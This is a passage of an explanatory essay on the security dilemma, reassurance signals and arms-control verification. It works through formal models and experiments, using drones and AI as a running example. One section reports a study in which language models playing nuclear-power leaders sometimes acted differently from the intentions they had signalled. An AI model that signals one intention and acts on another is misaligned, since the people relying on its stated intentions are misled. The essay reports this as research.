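Jervis argued that if defensive weapons were easy to tell from offensive ones, peaceful states could recognise each other by buying only defensive weapons, and the security dilemma would almost disappear. But negotiators between the world wars spent much time trying to separate the two, with little success. The French foreign minister concluded that one could only enquire into the intentions of the country that owned the weapons, but the distinction was supposed to reveal those intentions. Even anti-aircraft missiles can support an invasion, as they did when Egypt attacked Israel in 1973.

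Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, adds that when defence has the advantage, every state wants defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives. He concludes that states can show their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart and neither has the advantage. Short-range interceptor drones might be easier to identify as defensive than most weapons, if they could not carry a warhead to the other side's cities.

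### The size of the first step

The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 were assumed, but in Kydd's full model they follow from what each kind of state stands to gain. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes that model as a game of two rounds. Both players choose to cooperate or defect, see what the other did, and choose again. The stakes in the first round are α times those in the second.

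Both kinds of state get −1 for being exploited and 0 if both sides defect. A peaceful state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, and for a hostile state these two payoffs are reversed. Suppose that trust is 0.3, that peaceful states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones don't, and that each state defects in the second round if the other defected in the first.

A hostile state that defects in the first round can expect 0.3 × 2α = 0.6α in that round and nothing in the second. If it pretends to be peaceful, it can expect 0.3α − 0.7α = −0.4α in the first round and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 from betraying a peaceful partner in the second. It will therefore reveal itself by defecting in the first round only if α is at least 0.6. A peaceful state can expect −0.1α in the first round and 0.6 in the second if it cooperates, compared with 0.3α if it defects, so it will cooperate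 as long as α is no more than 1.5. When α is between 0.6 and 1.5, cooperation in the first round proves that a state is peaceful.

The first step must be large enough that a hostile state won't imitate it for the sake of a bigger gain later, but small enough that peaceful states will dare to take it. Sceptics call this a "Goldilocks problem" and doubt that real conditions ever allow such a step. Kydd replies that a suitable range always exists, however low the initial trust, because a peaceful state gives up no chance of profitable exploitation when it cooperates.

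His answer is correct within the model, but the range of workable α can be very narrow. With these payoffs and trust of 0.1, α has to lie between 0.2 and 0.25. Governments can hardly measure the stakes of a drone agreement that precisely. Yoder and Haynes also found in the laboratory that low initial trust impeded cooperation much more than the theory predicts.

### Ways for a state to bind itself

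According to Yarhi-Milo, an action counts as costly if it uses up significant resources that a state cannot recover or severely limits what the state can do later. Political scientists call the first kind of cost "sinking costs" and the second "tying hands". Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that a purely hand-tying commitment costs an honest state nothing, because only states that break it are penalized, while honest and dishonest states both bear sunk costs. Yoder finds that nearly all the main ways of reassuring an adversary involve sunk costs.

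Destroying weapons hurts a hostile A, but it also leaves a peaceful A weaker against B and third countries. Suppose that a peaceful A would scrap its entire drone force with probability 0.3, and a hostile A with probability 0.05. If A did so, B's trust would rise from 0.3 to 0.72, more than in the original example. But seven out of ten peaceful governments would not take the step. Yoder notes a similar problem with arms control treaties. An equal treaty may attract a hostile state that expects to gain from it, so a state can show goodwill only by accepting terms that favour the other side.

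A gives up less by withdrawing forces, but can reverse the move more easily. B mainly gains the time A would need to bring the forces back. Military experts at an interwar disarmament conference classed weapons as purely defensive if they could not move under their own power or could move only after a long delay. By the same reasoning, B should care more about the fuel depots and repair workshops that A moves than about the drones, which can fly back in an hour.

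Admitting inspectors comes closer to pure hand-tying, because a state with nothing to hide loses little except the military secrets that inspectors may learn. A hostile A that is already cheating risks discovery, but one that plans to comply for now and cheat later can admit inspectors as safely as a peaceful state can. In that case, B learns only that A has not started cheating yet.

Third-party guarantees can work without changing B's opinion of A. If an ally promised B enough air defence to cut its loss from exploitation from 10 to 5, restraint would be B's better choice at any trust above 0.2, so B could stop arming at its initial trust of 0.3. Jervis describes a proposal of this type for Rhodesia, where many white residents were ready to leave because they feared being the last to go. Guaranteeing them a fair price for their property if they left would have made it safer to stay. B would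 then have to judge whether it can rely on the guarantor. A's allies might also punish it for breaking its word, but Yoder thinks this works only if A needs them, they can credibly threaten to leave, and they object to what A has done. Allies who also distrust B may not object.

If A passed a domestic law against autonomous weapons, its leaders would have to repeal or break the law before they could field any. But a later parliament can repeal a law, and Jervis observed that leaders cannot bind even themselves, let alone their successors. B cannot count on A's voters to hold leaders to the law either. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but Yoder reports that publics tend to punish concessions more than toughness, and that experiments have found the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint to be weak or absent. The *Summary of Decoding Intentions* from CSET, a Georgetown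 University research centre, recommends that governments make AI pledges that would cause them to lose money or reputation if they broke them. Weak public penalties are a problem for this recommendation, because such a pledge reassures B only if someone would impose the loss.

### Whether states can know each other's intentions

Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato think formal models of reassurance are largely irrelevant. They hold that great powers can almost never be confident about each other's intentions, and so have to prepare for the worst. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions.

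He summarised his reasons in an International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Only a handful of people know a government's plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Great powers seldom make deep arms cuts because cuts could leave them exposed and make them look irresolute. Hostile states try to appear peaceful, and peaceful states may act tough to deter attack. Even if B knew A's present intentions, new leaders, technologies or alliances might change them.

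In a later book, Rosato argues that the Soviet Union and the United States still mistrusted each other at the end of the Cold War, Kydd's main example of successful reassurance.

Charles Glaser, Kydd and two other scholars replied to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). In Yoder and Haynes's summary, Kydd, Glaser and others argue against worst-case thinking on the grounds that a rational state cannot ignore evidence merely because it is imperfect. If peaceful states are more likely than hostile ones to make a certain concession, seeing it must raise B's trust at least a little. Arming is also risky, since it may start a hostile spiral with a state that meant no harm. Kydd and Glaser accept that some signals disadvantage peaceful states too, for instance when defensive weapons are less efficient than offensive ones.

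Kydd and Glaser have the stronger logical argument. Rosato shows that B can't be certain, but in the example B needs only 0.6 confidence that A is peaceful, and an offensive realist would have to explain why a sure loss of 4 is always better than a small risk of losing 10. Rosato's evidence that a hostile state can easily imitate a peaceful one is harder to dismiss. Yoder agrees that this is a serious obstacle when a state is growing stronger. If A is hostile and its power is rising, it has a strong reason to behave well until it has risen, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers found it so hard to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. In the example, rising power has the same effect as the software change, since it raises the probability of a false concession from 0.2 towards 0.8.

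The chance that A's intentions will change can also undo a successful concession. In the original example, B's trust rose to 0.66. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a peaceful A will turn hostile before B can rearm, the probability that A will still be peaceful by then is about 0.59, just below what B needs. Much depends on how long B needs to rearm. If B could rearm within weeks of a warning, it could show restraint this year and reconsider next year, and a change of government in A would be a reason to watch more closely rather than to arm. But if A could convert its drones overnight, B would have to judge today what every government of A might do before B's defences were ready.

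## Formal models of inspection

Suppose A and B sign a drone ban and A admits inspectors. The more often the inspectors would miss a violation, the less B can rely on the treaty.

### Sampling

A keeps 200 drones and declares that all of them are remotely piloted, but ten carry forbidden software that lets them choose their own targets. Inspectors examine 20 at random. Assume for now that they recognise a forbidden drone whenever they examine one.

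The inspectors miss the violation only if all ten forbidden drones are among the 180 they leave alone. For one forbidden drone, the chance of this is 180/200. If it escapes, 179 of the other 199 drones also go unexamined, so the chance for the next is 179/199, and so on down to 171/191 for the tenth. The chance that all ten escape is therefore

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34,

and the inspectors find at least one with a probability of about 66 per cent.

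Now suppose A's crews try to erase the forbidden software before the inspectors arrive, and succeed with each drone nine times out of ten. A forbidden drone exposes A only if the inspectors pick it and the erasure has failed. Each of these has a probability of 0.1, so each drone exposes A with a probability of 0.01. The chance that none of the ten does so is about 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, so the probability of detection falls to about 10 per cent. If A could erase the software from all ten at once, and this worked nine times out of ten, the probability of detection would fall below 7 per cent.

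A larger sample solves only one of these problems. The inspectors could raise their chance of detection to 95 per cent by examining 51 drones if there were no erasure. With erasure, examining all 200 would give them only a 65 per cent chance, because the chance of detecting nothing would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. B would gain more from shorter notice or tamper-proof records of software changes than from extra inspectors.

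Sampling suits Nitze's standard of effective verification, which tolerates small violations. A sample of 20 would find a single forbidden drone only one time in ten, even without erasure, but if A had 50 forbidden drones, the sample would almost certainly include at least one.

### False alarms and deterrence

Real tests also raise false alarms. If a test wrongly flags one lawful drone in a hundred, an inspection of 20 lawful drones has about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of producing at least one alarm. With ten such inspections a year, an honest A would almost certainly face an accusation eventually.

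How seriously B should take an alarm depends on what it believed beforehand. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A has ten forbidden drones. Without erasure, a cheating A would trigger an alarm about 72 per cent of the time, counting false ones. By Bayes' rule, an alarm raises B's suspicion to

(0.1 × 0.72) / (0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.18) ≈ 0.31.

A is still more likely to be honest than not. With erasure, a cheating A would trigger an alarm only 26 per cent of the time, and an alarm would raise B's estimate of the probability that A is cheating from 10 to about 14 per cent. B could examine flagged drones again with a different test, which would remove most false alarms if the two tests don't make the same mistakes.

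A clean inspection can be just as uninformative if A can erase its software. With a test that raises no false alarms, finding nothing should then lower B's suspicion only from 10 to about 9 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent if A can't erase it.

Inspections may still deter violations that they would often miss. Suppose A gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses L if B catches it. With a 66 per cent chance of detection, A expects to lose by cheating whenever L is more than about 0.5. With a 10 per cent chance, L has to be more than 9. Ten independent inspections at 10 per cent each would catch A a little under two-thirds of the time, but that helps B only if A can't use the drones before the later inspections.

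### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the transparency-security trade-off is why states don't often accept arrangements such as letting B keep inspectors at every base, day and night. These inspections would cost very little compared with an arms race, so states should accept them often if fear of cheating were the only obstacle to arms control.

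In their model, A decides each year whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest secretly in new arms. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, B finds out at once, but too late to stop it. If it fails, B detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when A admits inspectors. As in Powell's model, δ discounts next year's benefits. A deal can deter A from cheating if

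δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, W is what A could expect from a conflict once it had armed, and V is what A gets if B punishes it. The right-hand side is A's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most that B can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that B learns of the cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement.

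Suppose the whole stream of benefits is worth 10 and δ is 0.9. Without a deal, the two states would fight, leaving A with 3 and B with 6.5, so a deal saves 0.5. If A armed, it could expect 5.5. If k is 0.15 and λ is 0.2, A's temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 2.5 − 0.15 = 0.30, and the threatened loss is 0.09 + 0.36τ. B therefore needs a τ of at least 0.58. If its satellites and spies already achieve that level, the two states can make a deal without inspectors.

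If B can't reach this level alone, A has to open its bases to B's inspectors, and the deal must then also meet a security requirement. B could use what its inspectors learn to attack A, and A could expel them and start arming, so each state must get at least as much from keeping the deal as it would from breaking it in this way.

Suppose inspections raise τ to 0.65, and what the inspectors learn would improve B's result in a war by 0.1, to 6.6, at A's expense. The minimum τ rises to 0.63, so monitoring at 0.65 is still sufficient. B's option of attacking next year is worth 0.9 × 6.6 = 5.94, and A's option of expelling the inspectors and arming is worth 3. Adding this year's benefits of 1 gives a total of 9.94, just within the 10 available. But if the inspectors learned enough to improve B's result by 0.3, the total would be 10.12, and no division of the benefits could satisfy both states.

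An agreement is impossible when even the least monitoring that would deter A reveals too much for A to be safe. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make agreement even harder, because A might be punished even if it complied. In an online appendix, they extend the model to two states that can both arm and inspect each other, and reach much the same conclusions.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly B could respond. B would respond just as slowly without a deal, so a perfectly monitored deal could not leave it worse off. The deals in the model only stop new arming, so this result need not contradict Nitze's insistence on timely detection. If B had scrapped its own drones or neglected its air defences because it trusted the treaty, a sudden breakout by A would hurt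 B more than if it had never signed.

### Evidence from three settings

Coe and Vaynman tested the model against what governments said and did in three settings. Arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In one, Iraq between 1990 and 2003, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because he feared they would help the United States overthrow him.

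Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have monitored them. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", giving France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

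A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but disclose more American secrets. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but limited missiles in the 1970s once satellites could count them. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections that both sides thought safe.

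These cases support the claim that governments worry about what inspectors might learn. They are weaker evidence that this worry, rather than general hostility, prevented agreement. Coe and Vaynman judge the severity of the trade-off largely from what policymakers thought at the time, which can change with the politics. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders decided that their military had exaggerated the danger of inspections, perhaps partly because they already wanted a deal.

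### Dual-use technology

The trade-off is worse for some weapons than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) trace the difference to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert a civilian version into a weapon. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors at a plant for a widely used technology are more likely to learn secrets about something else.

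Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies, some of them in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles from 1970. States reached agreements with few difficulties over information. | 16 cases, including warships and armoured vehicles. Agreements relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections. |
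| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements allowed intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones from 2006, biotechnology from 1953 and space technology from 1970. Almost no agreements emerged. |

They call the last group the "dead zone". Its one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, had serious verification problems.

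The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that changed category. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities, and the United States wanted inspectors to visit both. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites, and American negotiators no longer demanded inspections.

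By contrast, the peaceful and military uses of satellites became harder to distinguish. Early satellites had narrow purposes, and American intelligence thought it could identify any that carried nuclear weapons. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite either to repair it or to disable it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but could find no acceptable way to prove it.

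But the dead zone contains only five cases, and the same two scholars both assigned the categories and assessed the negotiations. The absence of a treaty is also weak evidence about verification if the main powers wanted the weapon more than a limit on it.

Vaynman and Volpe put recent military drones in the dead zone because many look like their civilian counterparts, and commercial competition has made them cheap enough to use for many tasks. Autonomous drones fit the dead zone even better, because B has to distinguish A's forbidden drones from its permitted piloted ones as well as from civilian ones. Larger drones built to carry heavy weapons are easier to tell from civilian ones, but B can't tell from their size whether a person or software chooses their targets.

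AI models probably score worse than drones on both scales. A model is a file, so it has no shape or heat signature that would distinguish a military version from a civilian one. Inspectors might need access to a model's inner workings to learn what it can do, and that access could reveal secrets about many other products and weapons. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to limit military AI to fail even after its uses become clearer. This is a forecast, since AI as such is not among their 24 technologies.

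One proposal is for states to regulate behaviour instead, for example by banning autonomous attacks on cities. Neither A nor B would then have to open its laboratories, but as with any limit on use, each would learn of the other's violation only after it happened.

### Better sensors and better spying

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) argues that better sensors, which can let B see more without sending anyone into A, ease the trade-off in some circumstances and make it worse in others.

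Satellites are the favourable case because B can photograph A's bases with or without a treaty, so using the pictures to check compliance exposes nothing new. A also loses less by letting inspectors visit a base if satellites have already revealed its location. B can also publish commercial images as evidence without revealing what its own spy satellites can do.

When B's equipment has to operate inside A's territory, B needs to be able to prove that it is collecting only what the two states agreed. Vaynman calls this ability demonstrable control. A can confiscate an inspector's notes but not her memories, though it knows the limits of human eyesight. The two states can agree on a fixed camera's resolution and field of view. But a surveillance drone could leave its agreed route or carry a better sensor than B admits, and B might have to reveal its own military technology to prove otherwise.

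AI creates a similar difficulty after an inspection. A may be willing to show inspectors a hangar door or a week of flight times because human analysts could learn little from either. But A can't be as sure what an AI system would infer by combining them with thousands of satellite images and intercepted messages. As B's AI systems improve, A may therefore have reason to reveal less, even if it is complying fully.

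A could also use AI to hide violations. By 2021 researchers had shown that a few stickers could make image-recognition software misread a street sign, and that AI could produce fake satellite pictures with invented roads and buildings. A could use the same methods to hide lawful secrets, which would make it more willing to accept inspections, but Vaynman thinks they would be more useful for hiding violations.

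She bases her predictions on reasoning about how the technologies work, not on trials of treaties that use them. She recommends that rivals build inspection tools together so that both sides understand the tools' limits. She thinks cameras and human eyes may remain the main tools because governments know what these can reveal.

### Proving a fact without revealing the secret

Some physicists have tried to build instruments that confirm compliance and reveal nothing else, mainly to verify nuclear warheads. Inspectors need to know that an object awaiting destruction is a real warhead, but its owner can't let them learn its design.

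One solution is an information barrier, a sealed device with a green and a red light. Britain and Norway tried out a prototype in joint exercises in the late 2000s. Norway played the nuclear power, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium in a mock bomb. The exercises could test the equipment and the procedures for escorting inspectors, but not how well the device would identify a real warhead.

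An information barrier still uses a computer to handle the secret measurements, so each side has to trust electronics that the other could have altered. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, point out that the owner might rig the device to show a pass, or the inspector might make it leak data.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method of inspecting warheads that never records secret information. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone a claim is true without revealing anything else. The claim here is that an object is identical to a reference warhead, which the inspectors might choose from a missile in active service.

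The method passes a beam of neutrons through the object and onto a set of detectors. Suppose a detector would record 1,200 neutron hits with nothing in the way, and 700 with the reference warhead in front of it. Before the inspection, the owner privately exposes that detector to 500 hits, and does the same for the others with the number each position requires. If the inspected object matches the reference, every detector ends up at about 1,200. The inspector could have predicted this result without any warhead present, so she learns nothing about the design. If the object is different, some totals will differ from 1,200, and their pattern may reveal part of the design, which gives the owner another reason not to cheat.

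The owner might try to match fake warheads with detectors prepared for fakes. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object. Suppose there are ten objects, of which one is the genuine reference and nine are fakes, and the owner has prepared one genuine set of detectors and nine fake ones. Everything matches only if the genuine set happens to go with the reference, which has a probability of 0.1. Otherwise there is a mismatch, and if the test misses mismatches one time in ten, the owner escapes with a total probability of

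0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Repeating the test with fresh sets of detectors would reduce this to about 0.04.

Philippe and colleagues carried out an early experiment using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel instead of warheads. They hid the cubes under an aluminium hood and passed 14-million-electronvolt neutrons through them to seven detectors. The detectors were tubes of liquid droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them, so they had no electronics to tamper with. The team compared one matching pattern of cubes and four altered ones with the reference pattern, measuring each ten times. They report that the method could confirm that objects were practically identical without revealing their shape or composition, and could detect objects that differed significantly.

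This was a proof of principle with a single beam energy and a single viewing angle. A determined cheat would design a fake to look right from that angle, so real inspections would need several angles. A later study, *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), used slower neutrons, which are better at identifying particular nuclear materials. It tested the method only in computer simulations, on a hollow sphere of nuclear material. It left open how small differences between real warheads of the same type would affect the results.

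Even a perfect version would prove only that the objects A presents match the reference. It couldn't detect warheads hidden elsewhere. It would be even less useful for A and B's drones, because a piloted drone and an autonomous one with the same hardware would look identical in the neutron beam. B would need to compare their software without reading it, which is closer to the cryptographic checks that engineers propose for AI chips. B would also need some assurance that A didn't load different software after the inspectors left.

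## Experiments and statistical studies of trust and commitment

Models of commitment and reassurance assume that A and B calculate correctly and care mainly about the outcome. Researchers have tested parts of this on paid volunteers and survey respondents, and looked for the same patterns in records of wars and treaties.

### Bargaining with a rival that will grow stronger

Dustin Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), turned Fearon's account of preventive war into a game for 72 students. He paired them anonymously and gave each pair one point, worth a dollar, to divide in every round. Player A offers B a share. If B accepts, they split the point and a computer decides at random whether they play another round. If B refuses, both lose 0.2 points, and a lottery gives one of them the whole point in that round and every later one. A has a 30 per cent chance of winning the lottery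 in the first round and 70 per cent from the second round on, so refusing the first offer is the game's equivalent of a preventive war.

For half the students, the chance of another round was always 70 per cent. The game then lasts 3.3 rounds on average, so a B who refuses at once can expect 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 ≈ 2.13 points. A B who accepts enters the second round in the weaker position, where the lottery would be worth only 0.3 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 0.8 and A has no reason to offer more than that. Even if A offered the whole first point, accepting would be worth only 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.56, so B should refuse any first offer.

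For the other students, the chance of another round was 30 per cent. Refusing at once is then worth 0.8 points. Accepting is worth the offer plus about 0.07 from later rounds, so B should accept any offer of at least 0.73. In general, B should refuse every first offer if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where δ is the chance of another round, p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning in the first round and afterwards, and c is B's cost of fighting. The left-hand side is 0.19 in the long games and −0.09 in the short ones, while the right-hand side is 0.018 and 0.098.

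Each student played every other student in the session once, and then again in a second set of games. In the second set, when the players had some experience, they refused 63 per cent of first offers in the long games and 51 per cent in the short ones. If the length of the game made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in the predicted direction about 8 per cent of the time, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is stronger after accounting for the size of the offer. Players in both groups refused nearly all offers of less than half. They refused 61 per cent of the other offers in the long games and 45 per cent in the short ones, a difference that meets the threshold.

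The model thus predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. Under the model, B should have refused every first offer in the long games and none in the short ones. The players in A's position explain part of the difference. In the short games they offered 0.63 on average, which is less than B should accept, so many of the refusals were sensible. The average was only 0.56 in the first set of games, which suggests that players were learning. But more than a third of the players in the long games accepted a first offer that they should have refused under the model.

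Tingley ran the experiment in a laboratory because it is hard to measure how much weight a government gives to the future. His instructions did not mention states or wars, and he left open whether political leaders would behave as students do. Even so, the result suggests that a long future can make cooperation harder if A is about to become stronger, because B has more years of bad bargains to fear. Many scholars have argued that rivals cooperate more when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, but they usually had the prisoner's dilemma in mind.

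Fearon's other main explanation for war was private information. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) used laboratory games to separate its effect from that of the commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased the number of conflicts. When power was about to shift, adding private information made no significant difference. This fits Fearon's later finding that civil wars go on long after the two sides have learned each other's strength. However, the experiment may have missed a real effect, and private information may matter more between rivals whose relative power is stable.

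Experiments played for a few dollars can reproduce the structure of a problem whose real stakes include war, because the models depend on the relative size of the payoffs. To check realism, Quek also examined Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War. One case can show that leaders have sometimes reasoned as the model's players do, but not how often.

People also keep some promises that the models predict they will break. The experiments in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* tested a situation much like Powell's lottery, in which a dissatisfied player could ignore the outcome of a non-binding procedure and start a conflict. Participants often accepted the outcome and avoided conflict. This is encouraging, but it may not be enough for B, which has to judge one particular A. Players who honoured a bad result also lost only some money.

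### What announcing a concession adds

Starting in the 1970s, psychologists tested GRIT, Osgood's plan of announced concessions, in repeated prisoner's dilemma games. Subjects believed, or at least acted as if they believed, that they were playing against another person, but the experimenters had fixed the partner's strategy in advance.

Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of a game. The GRIT partner stated its general intention, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when a subject exploited it. Other subjects faced a partner that made deceitful announcements, one that cooperated half the time, or one that silently played tit-for-tat, copying the subject's previous move. GRIT produced more cooperation than any of these from both groups and individuals. In the last ten rounds, every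 partner cooperated consistently without announcing anything, and GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end. This may mean that announcements win cooperation sooner, but that consistent cooperation eventually wins it too.

Because the tit-for-tat partner was silent, this experiment could not show whether GRIT's advantage came from its words or its moves. *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981) came closer to isolating the effect of the words. Its 48 subjects played a partner that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After the tenth round, some subjects received a handwritten note that promised cooperation if they cooperated too. Others received a note that promised cooperation outright and explained that this was how both players would earn the most. A third group received no note.

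Both notes increased cooperation, and the unconditional one increased it more. The difference between the notes was greatest in the last ten rounds, although by then the partner made the same moves in all three conditions. An announcement can therefore change how people respond to a concession. Attaching a condition may weaken the effect, perhaps because "if you cooperate, I will" leaves the other side to go first.

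In Betz's (1991) *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, eighty subjects played a game described as an arms race, with six possible choices in each round instead of two. Their partner used either GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without messages. GRIT with messages produced the most cooperation, and messages also made subjects less likely to deceive the GRIT partner. But subjects exploited the GRIT partner more often than the tit-for-tat partner. An exploited partner in a laboratory loses some points, but A could lose a war if it were exploited once after a concession that left its air defences open. This is why Osgood wanted the early steps to be small.

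A state that makes the first concession usually doesn't know how the other will respond. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979), 96 subjects moved before, after or at the same time as their partner. GRIT increased cooperation in all three cases, even when subjects could see that their partner had cooperated and could exploit this without risk. Subjects who moved second were otherwise less cooperative, so GRIT's announcements seem to have helped when the temptation to exploit a partner was greatest.

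GRIT also worked on people who were not cooperative to begin with. In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) first sorted 87 subjects into cooperators and competitors. Both types responded cooperatively to GRIT, but neither did so to tit-for-tat or to a partner that cooperated every time. Cooperation may look like weakness or an accident unless the other side has a reason for it, which an announced policy provides.

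The partner's behavior before making peace also mattered. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976), 60 women could fine an uncooperative opponent ten points. The opponent retaliated against the first fine, by an amount that varied between subjects, and later sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. At first, women who had lost ten points in retaliation cooperated more than those who had lost five or twenty. This suggests that a former enemy's peace offer may be more credible if it has a reputation for measured retaliation. However, this is only one experiment, and losing points is much milder than a military attack.

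These results support announcing concessions, but B can't use them to decide how much to trust A. The experiments can't provide the probabilities for Kydd's model, because the experimenters decided what the partner would do. They measured how people respond to a conciliatory partner, not how often a hostile one would pretend to be conciliatory. Cooperation from a competitor is also ambiguous, because the competitor may have come to want a better relationship or may have seen that a generous partner was worth keeping for another twenty rounds.

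Much of this evidence also comes from one psychologist, Svenn Lindskold, and his collaborators. Betz's experiments at another university make this less of a concern, though they used a similar game.

### Reassuring people who already distrust the sender

In Kydd's model, B knows how hard a concession would be for a hostile state to imitate. Real observers have to judge this, and their existing opinions may influence the judgement. Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun tested this in *The Price of Peace* (2020) with two survey experiments on the American public. Both concerned the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme.

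Kertzer and his co-authors found that costly signals changed opinions most among people who least needed reassurance, and pushed opinions further apart. The researchers attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's general outlook and find fault with evidence that doesn't.

The example of A's drones shows how such a split could arise. Suppose B's foreign minister puts the probability that A is peaceful at 0.6, and its defence minister at 0.3. A then scraps half its attack drones. Both think a peaceful A would do this with probability 0.9. The foreign minister thinks a hostile A would do it with probability 0.2, but the defence minister suspects a trick and puts that probability at 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the foreign minister's trust rises to 0.87 and the defence minister's only to 0.33. The gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.54, although both have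 reasoned consistently from their own beliefs.

Members of the public do not see intelligence reports and bear less responsibility than ministers for being wrong. Surveys also record reactions to a short description rather than to years of compliance. But governments answer to voters and contain sceptics too. If A wants to persuade B's defence minister, it should find out which concession that minister thinks a hostile state would find too damaging to make, because enlarging a concession the minister already dismisses may achieve little.

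### Language models in simulated crises

In a study published in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. He compared the intentions that each model signalled to its opponent with the actions it then chose, and found that the models sometimes did not act as they had signalled. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to give way, though some reduced the level of violence.

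Conflicts sped up when both players had high credibility. A reputation for doing what one says makes promises of restraint more believable, but it also makes threats more believable, and the other side may respond by preparing to fight.

These results do not describe how governments behave, because a language model has no population to protect, no cabinet to consult and no career at risk. It has learned from text that includes strategic theory and fiction about nuclear war, and its choices may depend on how the researcher words the scenario. Newer models may also play differently from these three. The simulation is more relevant to a government considering advice from such a model in a crisis, since the model's stated intentions are not a reliable guide to its later choices.

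### The selection problem in studies of real agreements

Laboratory researchers assign participants to conditions at random, whereas governments choose which treaties to sign and may sign only those they already intend to keep. A treaty could therefore look effective without having changed anyone's behaviour.

Suppose that 60 pairs of states are on fairly good terms and each has a 10 per cent chance of war, while 40 pairs are hostile and each has a 50 per cent chance. Fifty of the friendlier pairs sign a non-aggression pact, but only ten of the hostile ones do. Even if the pact has no effect, about 10 of the 60 pairs that signed will fight, or 17 per cent. Among the 40 that did not sign, about 16 will fight, or 40 per cent. An analyst who compared only these two rates would wrongly conclude that the pact had prevented more than half the wars among the pairs that signed.

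The bias can also make peacekeeping look less effective than it is. Peacekeepers may go mainly to places where the peace is weakest. If they cut the risk of war there from 50 to 25 per cent, but the risk in places without them is only 10 per cent, a simple comparison would suggest that peacekeepers raise the risk of war.

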